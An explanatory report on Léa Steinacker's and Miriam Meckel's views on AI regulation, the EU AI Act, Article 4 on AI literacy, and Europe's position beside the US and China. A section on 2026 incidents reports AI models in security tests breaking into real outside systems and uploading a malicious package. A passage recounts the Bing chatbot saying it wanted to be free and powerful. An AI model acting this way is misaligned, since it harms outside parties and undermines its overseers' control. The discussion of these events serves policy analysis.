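# Léa Steinacker on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and Europe's position

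## Who is Léa Steinacker, and where has she set out her views on governing AI?

Léa Steinacker (born 1989) is a German social scientist, entrepreneur and journalist who works on the effects of artificial intelligence on people and organisations. Her best-known work is *Alles überall auf einmal* ("Everything everywhere all at once"), a 2024 bestseller she wrote with Miriam Meckel, professor of communication management at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. One chapter deals with AI regulation. The book came out around the time the European Parliament passed the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets duties for makers and users of AI based on the risk of each use.

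Meckel is a co-author of nearly everything Steinacker has published on AI, so describing Steinacker's own views on regulation requires keeping track of who wrote what.

### Career

Steinacker grew up in Germany, Australia and Wales, according to the London Speaker Bureau profile *Léa Steinacker*. She studied international affairs at Princeton, with a year at the American University in Cairo, and then worked for human rights and social justice organisations in Bosnia-Herzegovina, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. She received a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School in 2015.

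After Harvard she joined *WirtschaftsWoche*, a German business weekly, and in 2017 became its chief innovation officer. She also wrote for the magazine about the future of work and about technology and society. As a journalist, she interviewed Joy Buolamwini, who campaigns against bias in facial recognition.

In 2018 Steinacker, Meckel, the entrepreneur Verena Pausder and the magazine's publisher, Handelsblatt Media Group, started ada, which became the company ada Learning in 2020. It trains employees of large listed companies, smaller firms, governments and NGOs to work with new technology. Steinacker was at first its chief innovation officer. By November 2023 she was chief operations officer, according to the University of St. Gallen's profile *Dr. Léa Steinacker* (2023), and in February 2024 she became executive chairwoman. She left that role in September 2025, though London Speaker Bureau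 is the only source for that date.

Alongside this, she completed a doctorate at St. Gallen in 2022. Her advisers were Damian Borth, who works on artificial intelligence, and Veronica Barassi, who works on digital anthropology. Her thesis, *Code Capital*, sets out a framework for studying the social effects of AI systems from design to deployment.

Léa Steinacker's website lists her main job as chief executive of GaiaLogic AG, which she describes as "a Swiss AI company". She also sits on the board of Weleda, which makes natural cosmetics and medicines, and used to advise the Swiss media group Ringier on AI. The GaiaLogic post seems recent, because Tech Europe's speaker page for its May 2025 conference, *Dr. Léa Steinacker*, still listed her as ada's chair and did not mention GaiaLogic. She therefore probably wrote both the thesis and the book before she ran an AI company of her own, though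 she was already selling AI training when the book came out.

She also teaches courses at St. Gallen, including "Social and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence" and "AI Governance: Perspectives from Asia", and has lectured at the Hertie School, a public policy school in Berlin, according to the Hertie School's profile *Lea Steinacker*. The second course title suggests that her knowledge of AI rules extends beyond Europe, but it doesn't show which rules she favours.

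### The book

The Hamburg publisher Rowohlt dates the first edition to March 2024. Nina Trippel, who reviewed it for the Berlin magazine Cee Cee, gives February, so copies may have reached shops slightly before the official date. The 416-page paperback, Meckel and Steinacker's *Alles überall auf einmal* (2025), came out on 17 June 2025 with a new foreword on recent developments in AI. Rowohlt advertises 30,000 copies sold. An English edition was published in 2025 as *Everything Everywhere All At Once: How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Our World*, and the publisher Hanbit Biz bought the Korean rights. The English subtitle omits the German one's reference to what people can gain from AI.

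*Alles überall auf einmal*, by Meckel and Steinacker, is an introduction to AI for general readers. In the prologue to the first edition, they say they want to guide newcomers and take those who already know the subject further. They draw on research and on their own travels, from San Francisco to Shanghai. The title comes from the 2022 film *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, whose heroine moves between parallel lives, and they use its multiverse to illustrate how AI could turn out very well or very badly. The possible outcomes they see range from relief from work, prosperity and even evolutionary progress to the decline of democracy, people being stripped of their rights, and dehumanisation.

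In the prologue, Meckel and Steinacker also briefly make the case that AI needs "ein paar Regeln" (a few rules). They name two principles: humans must remain a central part of how value is created, and they must have the decisive say over their own future. If knowledge of AI stays within small elite circles, they argue, many people will no longer know who or what is deciding for them, statistics will be used to disguise the exclusion of disadvantaged groups, and people will hand their autonomy to machines and the companies that operate them. These aims are broad, and could be used to justify either a strict licensing regime or a light law combined with a large public education programme. Readers have to go to the later chapters for anything more specific.

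The contents page, which bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, offers online together with the prologue, gives an idea of how much room the subject gets. The main text has thirteen numbered chapters between the prologue and an epilogue. Most of them concern other things: the history of AI, neural networks, economic growth, jobs, chatbots, deepfakes, intelligence and consciousness. Three come close to questions of governance:

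- Chapter 8, from page 205, asks what will become of politics, under the title "(Un)demokratische Dystopien" ("(Un)democratic dystopias").
- Chapter 9, from page 233, is about ethics and about AI that imitates values.
- Chapter 12, from page 319, has the title "Wir haben die Fäden in der Hand: Regulierungsansätze für KI" ("We hold the strings: approaches to regulating AI").

Chapter 13 begins on page 341, so chapter 12 is 22 pages long, or about 6% of the main text. That length, written for general readers, leaves little room for legal detail, and it would be unfair to read the chapter as a worked-out policy programme.

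Another agency, Speakers Associates, reports in its profile *Léa Steinacker* that the book reached the bestseller lists of *Der Spiegel* and *Manager Magazin*. In her review of *Alles überall auf einmal*, Trippel called it easy to read and very entertaining, and quoted the national weekly *Die Zeit*, which had praised it as an excellent introduction to AI. She liked that the authors concentrate on opportunities, in contrast to what she called "typical German angst". She did not discuss the chapter on regulation, so her praise is not evidence that its arguments are sound.

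### Sources for her views

Apart from the book, there are five kinds of material, and some are much better evidence of Steinacker's own position than others.

- The doctoral thesis. Steinacker is the sole author of *Code Capital*, which the academic publisher Nomos brought out in 2022. It is the only book-length work that is hers alone, and the safest basis for a claim about her own thinking. It came out in the year ChatGPT was released and two years before the AI Act became law.
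- Academic papers. Léa Steinacker lists seven. Three of them, from 2020 to 2022, deal with public attitudes to facial recognition; the 2021 paper compares citizens in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. A fourth, from 2022, reports a survey in four countries on whether people would accept an automated voting system. The other three are about quantum computing, including one on how governments write about quantum policy in their national strategies. The survey papers supply evidence on what the public will tolerate, which is a different matter from what the researchers think the law should allow.
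- Journalism. Her articles for *WirtschaftsWoche* belong here. In an interview with someone like Buolamwini, however, most of the opinions belong to the person answering the questions.
- Talks and media interviews. In 2023 she spoke in the opening session of the Europe Data Protection Congress, a meeting of privacy professionals, as the organiser's page, IAPP's *Léa Steinacker*, records. On 27 May 2025 she and Meckel gave a joint half-hour talk at the Tech Europe conference, "Humanity, AI and the Future of Europe", which Tech Europe filed under the themes of technological sovereignty and AI. Both listings give the occasion and nothing of what she said. Brief searches for interviews with Deutschlandfunk, ZDF and podcasts turned up none, which does not rule them out. NDR, *Die Zeit*, *Handelsblatt* and *WirtschaftsWoche* are the obvious places to look for more.
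- Agency texts. Speakers' agencies describe her views in order to sell her talks. Katharina Schlangenotto (2024), in *Social transformation expert Léa Steinacker*, an article for the agency Premium Speakers, attributes a few sentences to her directly, among them "Technology is not just a tool, but a reflection of our values". None of them is about regulation, and Schlangenotto does not give an occasion for any of them.

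One of the agency texts deals directly with European law. In it, Speakers Associates offers companies a talk by Steinacker on what the AI Act requires at different levels of risk, where gaps in compliance are likely to appear, and how to fit AI management to a firm's competitive strategy. According to the agency, the talk helps executives comply without treating the rules as a limit on what is possible. The text is good evidence that she speaks to boards about the Act but weak evidence of what she thinks of it, because the agency wrote it to attract bookings from companies that have to comply anyway.

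Meckel co-wrote the book and all seven papers on Steinacker's list. The two women also founded ada together and shared the stage in May 2025. They may well agree on most things, but readers cannot tell from a jointly written chapter which of them holds a view more strongly, or whether one gave way to the other. Meckel had also served as state secretary for media and international affairs in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, so a passage on what governments should do could owe as much to that experience as to Steinacker's degree in public policy. It is therefore sensible to credit the book's positions to both authors, and to leave out what Meckel has said elsewhere in her own name.

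### The AI Act in outline

The European Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March 2024, as GZERO Media reported in *How to govern the unknown*, an interview with the Bulgarian MEP Eva Maydell. The book's first edition is dated the same month, so Meckel and Steinacker must have finished their chapter on regulation before the vote. The latest version of the law they could have seen was probably the one negotiators agreed in December 2023, and they could not have drawn on any experience of the Act in practice. The 2025 foreword gave them a chance to cover later events, but only briefly.

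The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It mainly regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. AI for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring or medical devices, is legal but must meet strict requirements, including on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Transparency rules require that people know when they are talking to a chatbot and that deepfakes are labelled. Most other uses, such as spam filters, carry few or no duties under the Act.

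Duties under the EU AI Act depend on whether someone is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system for anything other than private purposes. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants and a bank uses it to choose whom to interview, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The firm has to do most of the work, designing and documenting the program so that it meets the requirements. The bank has to follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the program. If the bank puts its own name on the program or changes it substantially, it takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study of how the EU could make the law easier to apply, discusses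 that provision separately.

Models like the one behind ChatGPT fit badly into this scheme, because the same model can write a poem or screen a job application. The Act therefore has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which has applied since the summer of 2025, according to the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. Providers must disclose some information about how they trained these models, and the most powerful models face stricter rules. Violations can lead to heavy fines. Enforcement depends partly on national authorities, which member states had to name by 2 August 2025. Germany missed that deadline because its governing coalition had collapsed in late 2024, according to the Science Media Center.

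Article 4, on AI literacy, is the provision closest to Steinacker's own business. The version passed in 2024 requires providers and deployers to make sure their staff know enough about AI to use it competently and with awareness of its risks. The duty took effect in February 2025, when she was still chairing ada Learning, a company that sells such training.

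## Which risks should rules address first, and who should be responsible?

Meckel and Steinacker want regulators to begin with problems that AI already causes, such as discrimination. In the opening chapters of the book, they argue that AI is a tool that people make and steer, so people can decide how it develops. They also argue that rules give companies a reliable framework for innovation, and that those rules should deal with the immediate risks first. The evidence for these last two points is second-hand and comes from *Will AI change everything everywhere all at once?*, a review that NEXT Conference, the organiser of a digital conference in Hamburg, published in February 2024.

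### AI as a tool

At the end of chapter 1, Meckel and Steinacker state the book's thesis that AI should always support people, strengthen them and make them better. They think "enriched intelligence" or "machine usefulness" would have been a better name for the technology, and that people must treat it as what it is, "ein Werkzeug" (a tool). Elsewhere in the book, according to NEXT Conference, they propose "data-driven human amplifiers", partly because that term makes clear who is in control.

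In Chapter 2, the authors discuss Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 described what Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine could do and believed that such a machine only carries out orders. One lesson they draw from her is that people set the rules and decide what a machine may do. They then ask whether this is still true. The title of their chapter on regulation, "We hold the strings", suggests they think it is.

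Calling AI a tool can mean two different things, though. It can mean that some person or company should answer for whatever an AI system does, because they built it or chose to use it. It can also mean that people can reliably get the system to do what they want. Someone can be responsible for a system even if they can't control it, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even if he could not hold the dog.

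Rowohlt's publisher's summary, *EVERYWHERE ALL AT ONCE*, assures readers that they need not fear being replaced, because everything AI does depends on how people interact with it. Meckel and Steinacker are more careful in chapter 1. They write of a time when AI systems are "längst" (long since) superior to humans in cognition, and ask how people can continue to have a say in when, how and where these systems operate. Having a say is less than the decisive say they demand in the prologue.

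### Rules as a framework for innovation

NEXT Conference reports that the authors favour regulation in general because it creates a reliable framework for innovation. The review does not explain their reasoning further, but the usual argument is that companies need to know the rules before they invest. A company will hesitate to develop AI for hospitals, for example, if it does not know which tests the product must pass or who pays when a diagnosis is wrong. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, an overview of the AI Act, makes much the same argument, that the new risks lead to legal uncertainty and could slow the uptake of AI.

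This is a good argument for clear rules, but it doesn't show how strict they should be. A vague duty can leave companies less certain than before, and compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones. Even a light law could provide a reliable framework if it was clear and governments left it unchanged for long enough. We therefore learn more about what the authors want from their priorities than from their general support for regulation.

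### The five immediate risks

According to NEXT Conference, the chapter on regulation ends with a plea to focus on "immediate risks such as data protection, discrimination, content moderation, liability and sustainability". The chapter may name others, and nothing suggests that the list is ranked. It includes both harms, such as discrimination, and liability, which determines who pays for them. Any examples the book gives of these risks come from other chapters.

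Chapter 9 has a section on "the right to be forgotten by AI". European data protection law already allows people, in some circumstances, to have a company delete information about them. This is fairly easy with a customer database but much harder with a language model, which keeps no separate entry for each person. Training spreads what the model learns across its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Meckel and Steinacker say that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, has 175 billion of them.

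The authors describe language models as imitation machines that learn from the data people produce, which is why AI can reproduce human discrimination. If a company that seldom hired women for technical jobs trains a hiring program on its past decisions, the program may well continue the pattern while giving applicants scores that look neutral. In the prologue, the authors call statistics used in this way a "Feigenblatt" (fig leaf).

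The book's concrete example of content moderation is a *Time* investigation, which found that OpenAI had for a while used Kenyan workers, paid two dollars an hour, to remove violent, sexist and racist material. Meckel and Steinacker compare this to a 1931 science fiction story in which an entrepreneur hires 500 graduates to read books for five years and then has their brains removed to build a library. The comparison is about the drudgery behind a seemingly magical machine, so it concerns working conditions more than what platforms must take down, which is the question most people associate with content moderation. The plea in chapter 12 could cover either issue.

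The opening chapters contain no worked example of liability. The cover text lists self-driving cars and virtual medical assistants among the matters that should be settled sooner rather than later, and both raise the question of who pays after an accident. Paula Cipierre, then director of data ethics and innovation at ada Learning, discussed a case that shows why this can be difficult to answer. Her talk for Bavaria's chambers of commerce, *KI-Kompetenz gemäß Art. 4 KI-VO* (Cipierre, 2025), covered AI that helps doctors read medical images. A wrong diagnosis may be the provider's fault, if it trained the system on one-sided data, or the hospital's, if its doctors trusted the output too readily. Often both will be partly at fault, and the patient may have no way of finding out who was responsible.

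Sustainability is the least developed item. Chapter 9 has a section on "the global costs of AI", and chapter 13 labels one of its two futures "umweltverträglich" (environmentally sound). The obvious concern is the electricity that data centres use. It is unclear what the authors would require of the companies running them. "Environmentally sound" could mean a duty to publish energy figures or a cap on consumption, which are very different policies.

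### Warnings of AI beyond human control

Chapter 1 mentions the fear that AI could escape human control. Meckel and Steinacker introduce it by comparing the magic word "abracadabra" with the killing curse in the Harry Potter novels. They write that many people fear a similar destructive force in large language models. These people see the models as a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at everything. Such a system might reprogram itself and pursue its own goals, with humans as collateral damage.

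The authors then quote Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and left Google in May 2023 to warn of the dangers. In their German version, he describes humanity as only a passing phase in the development of intelligence. They present all this as the view of others, without adopting it or arguing against it. In the next paragraph they turn to the story of the 500 brains, and from there to how people can preserve and share knowledge.

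Their own view is clearer a few pages later, where they discuss a conversation between the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose and the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. The chatbot wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, independent and powerful. Meckel and Steinacker interpret this as imitation. In their view, a model trained on large amounts of chat from sites like Reddit will sometimes produce strange replies, and it does not know what love is when it declares its love. NEXT Conference likewise reports that they don't subscribe to any of the "doom theories".

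But they do seem to take the subject seriously. Chapter 9 has a section on the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and chapter 13 begins with the atomic bomb and "intelligent non-proliferation". Section titles can't show what the authors conclude, but these suggest that the authors put immediate risks first because they think regulators should start there, not because they ignored other risks.

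Others still defend the same priority. *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger* (Bergt, 2026) is an interview with a German AI researcher in the newspaper *taz*. Züger calls irresponsibility the main problem, and according to the newspaper's summary, she thinks technology bosses who talk about the end of humanity want to shift responsibility. That may be true of some of them. But it is a weak reply to Hinton, who left his job at a technology company before issuing his warning, and a bad motive would not make a warning false.

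### The priority after the 2026 break-ins

Events in 2026 are a harder test. In a September 2026 report, "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, examined four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

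None of Meckel and Steinacker's five risks describes this danger. They wrote their list in 2023, and even the paperback's new foreword came out a year before the incidents. The European Commission does have a category for particularly serious dangers from the most advanced models, which its *Scope and objectives* calls "systemic risks".

There are two replies on their behalf. First, the harms on the list did not go away in 2026. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program needs protection whether or not another model breaks out of a test. Second, liability, also on the list, could cover some of these cases. People at Anthropic chose to run the tests, and a human mistake connected the models to the internet. A company whose systems the models entered could in principle claim compensation from the developer for any loss. The idea of AI as a tool therefore still works quite well for deciding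 who is responsible.

It does much worse on control. The Bing chatbot only wrote that it wanted to be free, and the authors could reasonably attribute that to imitation. But a model that can run programs and reach the internet can do damage whether or not it understands or wants anything. Liability is also a poor remedy for such harm, because it works only after someone has noticed, traced and proved the damage. A malicious package in a public repository could cause small losses to many users who never learn where those losses came from. Preventing such harm requires rules on how developers isolate their tests and how quickly they must report a failure.

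The principle of starting with immediate risks can cover the new cases, since models breaking into real systems are now an immediate risk too, though the list would need a sixth item. The drawback, as the incidents show, is that regulators who wait until a danger is immediate will probably write the rule after the first accident. They can correct biased hiring software and compensate the applicants, but they may have less chance to repair the harm done by a more capable model outside its developer's control. That is why people who share Hinton's fear want rules earlier.

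### What companies, the state and individuals should do

Steinacker's own expectations of companies come out in her doctoral thesis. Steinacker (2022), in *Code Capital*, complains that many institutions have assessed AI with loose concepts and too narrow a focus on the technology, at the expense of its social context. "Code Capital" is her term for the combination of material and immaterial factors that gives an AI system its effect on society. Her framework sorts them under four headings, whose initials spell CODE:

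- Conception: who promotes the system, what story they tell about it, and what investors put in and expect to get back.
- Operations: the model, the user interface and the device.
- Data: how developers collect and prepare it, and the ethical concerns this raises.
- Environment: how people interpret the system, whether society accepts it, and what limits the law sets. The word refers to the social setting and has nothing to do with climate.

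She applied the framework to two real systems. One, FacesOfTheRiot, was a website that displayed faces taken from videos of the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021. Steinacker concluded from this case that even thoughtful aims can lead to unwanted results, and that the choice of technical features decisively affects how people use a system. She distinguishes detection, which finds a face in a picture, from recognition, which identifies whose face it is. Visitors to a site that only detects faces may still recognise someone they know.

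The other system, VocallyYours, turned text into synthetic speech and was still in its design phase. Here Steinacker stressed that developers should forecast and plan for misuse, such as identity fraud using an artificial voice. Both cases led her to recommend diverse representation in the design and the training data, so that systems do not exclude or harm some of their users.

On this view, companies should examine a system's purpose, data and likely misuse while they can still change it. The AI Act sorts systems mainly by use, so two programs for ranking job applicants fall into the same category. A CODE analysis could distinguish them because it also considers who paid for each program and what they hope to gain. The method takes more work and depends on companies being frank about their motives. Steinacker offers it as a shared vocabulary for people in technology and politics, a more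 modest aim than a legal duty. Chapter 9 of the book has a section on "Codekapital", so this is one idea in the joint work that clearly began with her.

Meckel and Steinacker ask the state to set the rules. In her research, Steinacker also raises the possibility that the state is part of the problem. Her thesis draws on a four-country survey about facial recognition, in which she and other researchers asked, among other things, how much respondents trusted government institutions and whether they thought their government had used surveillance against its own citizens. A government that limits facial recognition may also be one of its main users, so citizens have reason to ask who checks the government. The sources found include no statement by Steinacker on which authority should do this or what penalties she would want.

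Individuals are mostly responsible for learning about AI. Meckel and Steinacker write in chapter 1 that working well with AI takes practice, a rough understanding of what the systems do and a sense of what they are good for. In the prologue they urge readers to start gaining experience now, so that they can help shape what comes. They also warn there about knowledge that stays within elite circles and about a loss of autonomy. Learning addresses the first problem more than the second. A job applicant who understands machine learning well still can't inspect the program that rejected her. She needs a right to an explanation, or an authority that can demand the data.

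### AI literacy and Article 4

Article 4 of the AI Act makes employers responsible for part of this learning. Cipierre explained in her talk that employers must make their best efforts, and that the duty covers both staff and outsiders who handle AI systems on a company's behalf. Companies must take into account these people's knowledge, experience and training, the context in which they will use the system, and the people it will affect.

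Cipierre read this as requiring both basic knowledge and knowledge that fits a person's role. For the basics, employees should be able to recognise an AI system, know whether their employer is its provider or deployer, judge its opportunities and risks, and tell when it is high-risk. Beyond the basics, she advised companies to first train the people who operate high-risk systems.

The European Commission proposed weakening the duty within a year of its start, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package of proposed changes to EU digital laws. The proposal met resistance in the European Parliament, according to *AI training requirements should be reformed to be more practical*, which the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, published while the change was still pending. Companies should therefore check the current text of Article 4 before relying on the 2024 wording.

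The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung sided with the Commission. Its main complaint is that Article 4 leads to abstract, one-off courses that end in a certificate companies can show inspectors. Many courses teach types of machine learning, although the risk depends far more on where staff use a system and how much time they have to check its results. The foundation also argues that technical safeguards often work better than instruction. A company can tell employees not to enter trade secrets into a chatbot, but it is safer to choose a model and a storage location from which data cannot leak.

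The point about safeguards is convincing, though a company can do both. The complaint about one-off courses is a weaker argument against the law, because the 2024 text requires companies to consider context and prior knowledge, and a generic course for everybody ignores that half of the requirement. The foundation may still be right about what happens in practice, since it is easier to check a certificate than to check whether someone has learned anything. It gives no figures on how common such courses are or whether they reduce mistakes.

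ada Learning, which Steinacker then chaired, had a commercial interest in the duty. Its product list in Cipierre's slides, dated three days before Article 4 took effect, included "ada AI Literacy", an online course in the basics of AI literacy under that article. The slides also put the number of people who had completed ada's broader fellowship programme at 2,000, from more than 70 organisations. A law that obliges employers to see to their staff's AI skills is plainly good for such a business, and so is a book that tells readers they need to understand AI.

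This doesn't show that Steinacker's belief in education is insincere. ada was founded several years before the AI Act, so it cannot have been set up in response to Article 4. Cipierre's talk is evidence of what the company sold and how one of its employees read the law. No statement by Steinacker herself on Article 4 has been found, either on whether the duty should be binding or on the Commission's plan to weaken it.

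## How does she judge the EU AI Act and Europe's position beside the United States and China?

The sources consulted contain no verdict by Steinacker on the AI Act, in the book or since. She and Meckel favour regulation in general and have compared the European, American and Chinese approaches, but the sources don't show which they prefer. Other people have made most of the arguments in the public dispute about the Act, though she and Meckel share one of them, that rules give companies a reliable framework.

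### The comparison in chapter 12

According to the NEXT Conference review, the only account of the chapter found, Chapter 12 of the book describes the state of AI regulation at the end of 2023 in the EU, the United States, China and globally. The review mentions no preference among the four and no judgement of the AI Act. It quotes the authors' claim that "with the right rules, we can shape the future", which doesn't specify what the right rules are.

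The approaches differed a lot at the time. EU negotiators had just agreed on the AI Act. The US Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, but in October 2023 President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. China already had binding rules for public chatbots, which required providers to keep output in line with "core socialist values". The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had also signed a non-binding declaration on the risks of AI.

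The authors' choice of five immediate risks hints at their position. The AI Act deals most directly with discrimination, through its requirements for uses such as hiring. Other EU laws cover most of the rest: the General Data Protection Regulation covers data protection, the Digital Services Act covers content moderation, and rules on defective products cover liability. The list fits Europe's digital laws as a whole fairly well, but it doesn't amount to an endorsement of the AI Act, because someone could share all five priorities and still think the Act was the wrong place to start.

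In the prologue, Meckel and Steinacker want to protect people's freedom and autonomy to shape their own lives, which is hard to reconcile with rules that make chatbots follow a party line. The prologue gives much less indication of whether they would favor the European or the American approach. An American who wanted to leave discrimination to existing civil rights law and the courts could agree with all of it.

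Steinacker's earlier research compares public opinion in some of the same countries. In their 2021 paper on facial recognition, she, Meckel and the political scientist Genia Kostka found that acceptance was highest in China and lowest in Germany, with the United Kingdom and the United States in between. If rules should follow public opinion, this supports stricter limits in Germany than in China. But people may be reluctant to criticise surveillance in a survey if their government punishes critics. The researchers also did not present the result as a ranking of legal systems.

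### Her statements since the book

The sources consulted also contain no statement by Steinacker after March 2024 on the AI Act, Europe's dependence on American and Chinese developers, or European investment in AI. She may have discussed all three in her Tech Europe talk with Meckel in May 2025, but the programme does not record what they said.

On her website, Léa Steinacker says that her talks cover the practices organisations need to deploy AI "in a responsible and equitable manner". This is close to the advice in her thesis to examine a system's purpose, data and likely misuse early on. Her focus here is on what organisations should do, whatever the law requires, and the site does not mention the AI Act.

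It is therefore impossible to say whether her view has changed. The prologue in the March 2024 e-book calls Google's chatbot Bard, while the bpb version has "Gemini, formerly Bard", so somebody revised the text after Google changed the name. Both versions have the same passage calling for "a few rules". This is slight evidence that the authors saw no need to change their general principle at that point, but it is not evidence about the AI Act. If her view has changed, the foreword to the 2025 paperback is the most likely place to find the change.

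Her business interests have changed, however, from selling AI training to running GaiaLogic. The AI Act also applies to providers outside the EU that put their systems on the EU market, so GaiaLogic may have to comply, depending on what it sells and where. This is a reason to check the date of any later statement she makes about compliance costs.

### Regulating what Europe does not build

Critics of the AI Act object that Europe is regulating a technology it mostly does not build and burdening the European companies that could build it. Daniel Khachab, founder of Choco, which makes ordering software for restaurants and their suppliers, told the start-up news site Sifted that the Act "has to go" because it stalls the innovation it is supposed to regulate. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argues more broadly in his 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness that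 the EU's heavy regulation hinders growth, creates bureaucracy and prevents innovation.

The first half of the objection is largely true. At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind but make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Europe is still trying to close the gap with the United States (Kaufmann 2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*). Its leading independent developer, Mistral in Paris, was reportedly exploring a €3 billion funding round at a valuation of €20 billion (French Tech Journal, *Europe's AI sovereignty push gets complicated*). Even Mistral is helping Microsoft expand its computing capacity in Europe, in return for wider distribution of Mistral's models. Most of the chips for Europe's AI projects also come from the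 United States (Gerut 2026, *Getting control where we can*).

Europe can still have reason to regulate AI made elsewhere, just as countries set safety standards for imported cars and medicines because their own citizens use them. A German applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring program has the same complaint whether the program comes from Munich or California. This argument fits the authors' focus on immediate risks, though NEXT Conference does not report that they make it.

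The second half, about the burden on European firms, depends on the part of the Act. The duties for general-purpose models fall mostly on American companies, since they make most of the leading models. The duties for high-risk systems affect many more European firms, both as providers and as deployers. American competitors have to follow the same rules when they sell in Europe, but the Act can still favour them in practice, because a small firm spreads the cost of compliance over fewer sales.

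Partington cites a study in which the German AI Association and the venture capital firm General Catalyst say that compliance could cost start-ups €200,000 a year and take more than twelve months. That would be 10% of the budget of a start-up that spends €2 million a year, compared with 0.01% for a company that spends €2 billion. Both organisations have an interest in lighter rules. The figure also cannot apply to every start-up, because most uses of AI carry few or no duties under the Act. Ordering food for restaurants, for example, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Khachab's main product probably escapes the most expensive requirements.

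Draghi's best-known figure is weaker evidence than the start-ups' costs. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Europas digitale Innovationskraft im regulatorischen Korsett*, he counted about 13,000 EU legal acts between 2019 and his report, against 3,500 laws and 2,000 resolutions in the United States. EU legal acts range from major regulations to routine technical decisions, while the American figures seem to leave out federal agencies' rules. The comparison also covers all subjects, from farming to banking, so it cannot show how much the AI Act itself costs.

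The AI Act also can't have caused the gap its critics blame it for, because that gap existed before the Act's first duties took effect in February 2025. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in 2022. Expected rules and older laws may still have put off some investors. Kaufmann names funding as a challenge for European AI alongside regulation, and repealing the Act would not solve that problem or end Europe's dependence on American chips.

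Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, is among those who worry about the dependence itself. He argues that it gives Europe less of a voice in the world and less control over its own future, and exposes Europeans to surveillance and other digital threats. He also has a commercial interest in the argument, because Mistral sells an alternative. Meckel and Steinacker give a similar warning about lost autonomy, but theirs concerns people in general, and reading it as a demand for European models would be a stretch.

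### Clear rules as an advantage

Supporters of the Act reply that clear rules help companies by creating legal certainty and trust. In March 2024, the month the book came out, Kirsten Rulf, a partner at the consulting firm BCG, said the Act gives companies "the necessary framework to actually scale innovation" (*EU AI Act's Impact on Businesses*, BCG's 2024 summary of a Bloomberg podcast). Her view is very close to the book's argument about a reliable framework. Rulf is not a neutral judge, because she had helped negotiate the Act while working at the German Chancellery (Table.Media, *Digital expert Rulf*, 2025).

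Others with less at stake in the negotiations have said something similar. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act*, an interview about whether the law is a guardrail or an obstacle, Corina Apachiţe of the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO says that it has created a clear framework for using AI. When the Act was still a proposal, Christian Djeffal of the Technical University of Munich argued in Meinungsbarometer.info's *Wie gut kann die EU KI regulieren?*, a collection of expert opinions, that clear duties and limited liability could help start-ups. In the same collection, researchers from St. Pölten, in Austria, saw a danger for start-ups instead.

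Djeffal's point about liability is the most specific version of the argument. If the law specifies exactly what a developer must test and document, a developer who complies can estimate the remaining risk and perhaps insure against it. Without such a rule, a court decides after an accident whether the developer was careful enough. A large company can survive losing that case, but a start-up may not. Clear duties could therefore help small firms more than large ones, even though compliance costs small firms proportionally more.

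The argument about trust concerns customers, such as a hospital that wants to buy diagnostic software. The hospital can't easily tell a good product from a bad one, so it may not buy any. If every product has to meet the same standard, the hospital has less to fear, and careful developers no longer lose business to cheaper, more careless ones.

Of these points, only the one about a reliable framework for innovation comes from Meckel and Steinacker, and NEXT Conference attributes it to both of them. The review does not say that they expect the AI Act to create trust or legal certainty, or that they think strict rules will give European companies an edge. Their position is compatible with Rulf's but commits them to less, since they could believe that companies need rules and still think the EU had written bad ones.

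The biggest weakness of the reply is that the rules are often unclear. In a study that draws on 15 interviews, the Bertelsmann Stiftung found particular difficulties where the AI Act overlaps with other EU laws on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Small and medium-sized firms often struggle to work out which rules apply to a given use and how to show that they comply with all of them. Fifteen interviews can't establish how common the problem is, but they show that a law written to create certainty can fail to do so, leaving companies with the costs of regulation but without its main benefit.

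If the Bertelsmann Stiftung is right, people who share the authors' view should be among those asking for simpler rules. Khachab instead wants the Act loosened. Simplification could mean that a medical device needs one set of documents instead of two but still undergoes the same tests, while loosening would mean fewer tests or none.

### The postponed duties and the German law

The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of November 2025, was meant to simplify the rules, but it also postponed some of them. The duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. It argued that the technical standards were not ready, and without them companies would have had to guess how to meet the requirements.

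This reason is good by the authors' own standard, since a duty that nobody knows how to fulfil is hardly a reliable framework. But the delay means that companies that prepared for August 2026 spent their money early, and they may conclude that it is better to wait next time. People rejected by a biased program must also wait longer for the Act's protection.

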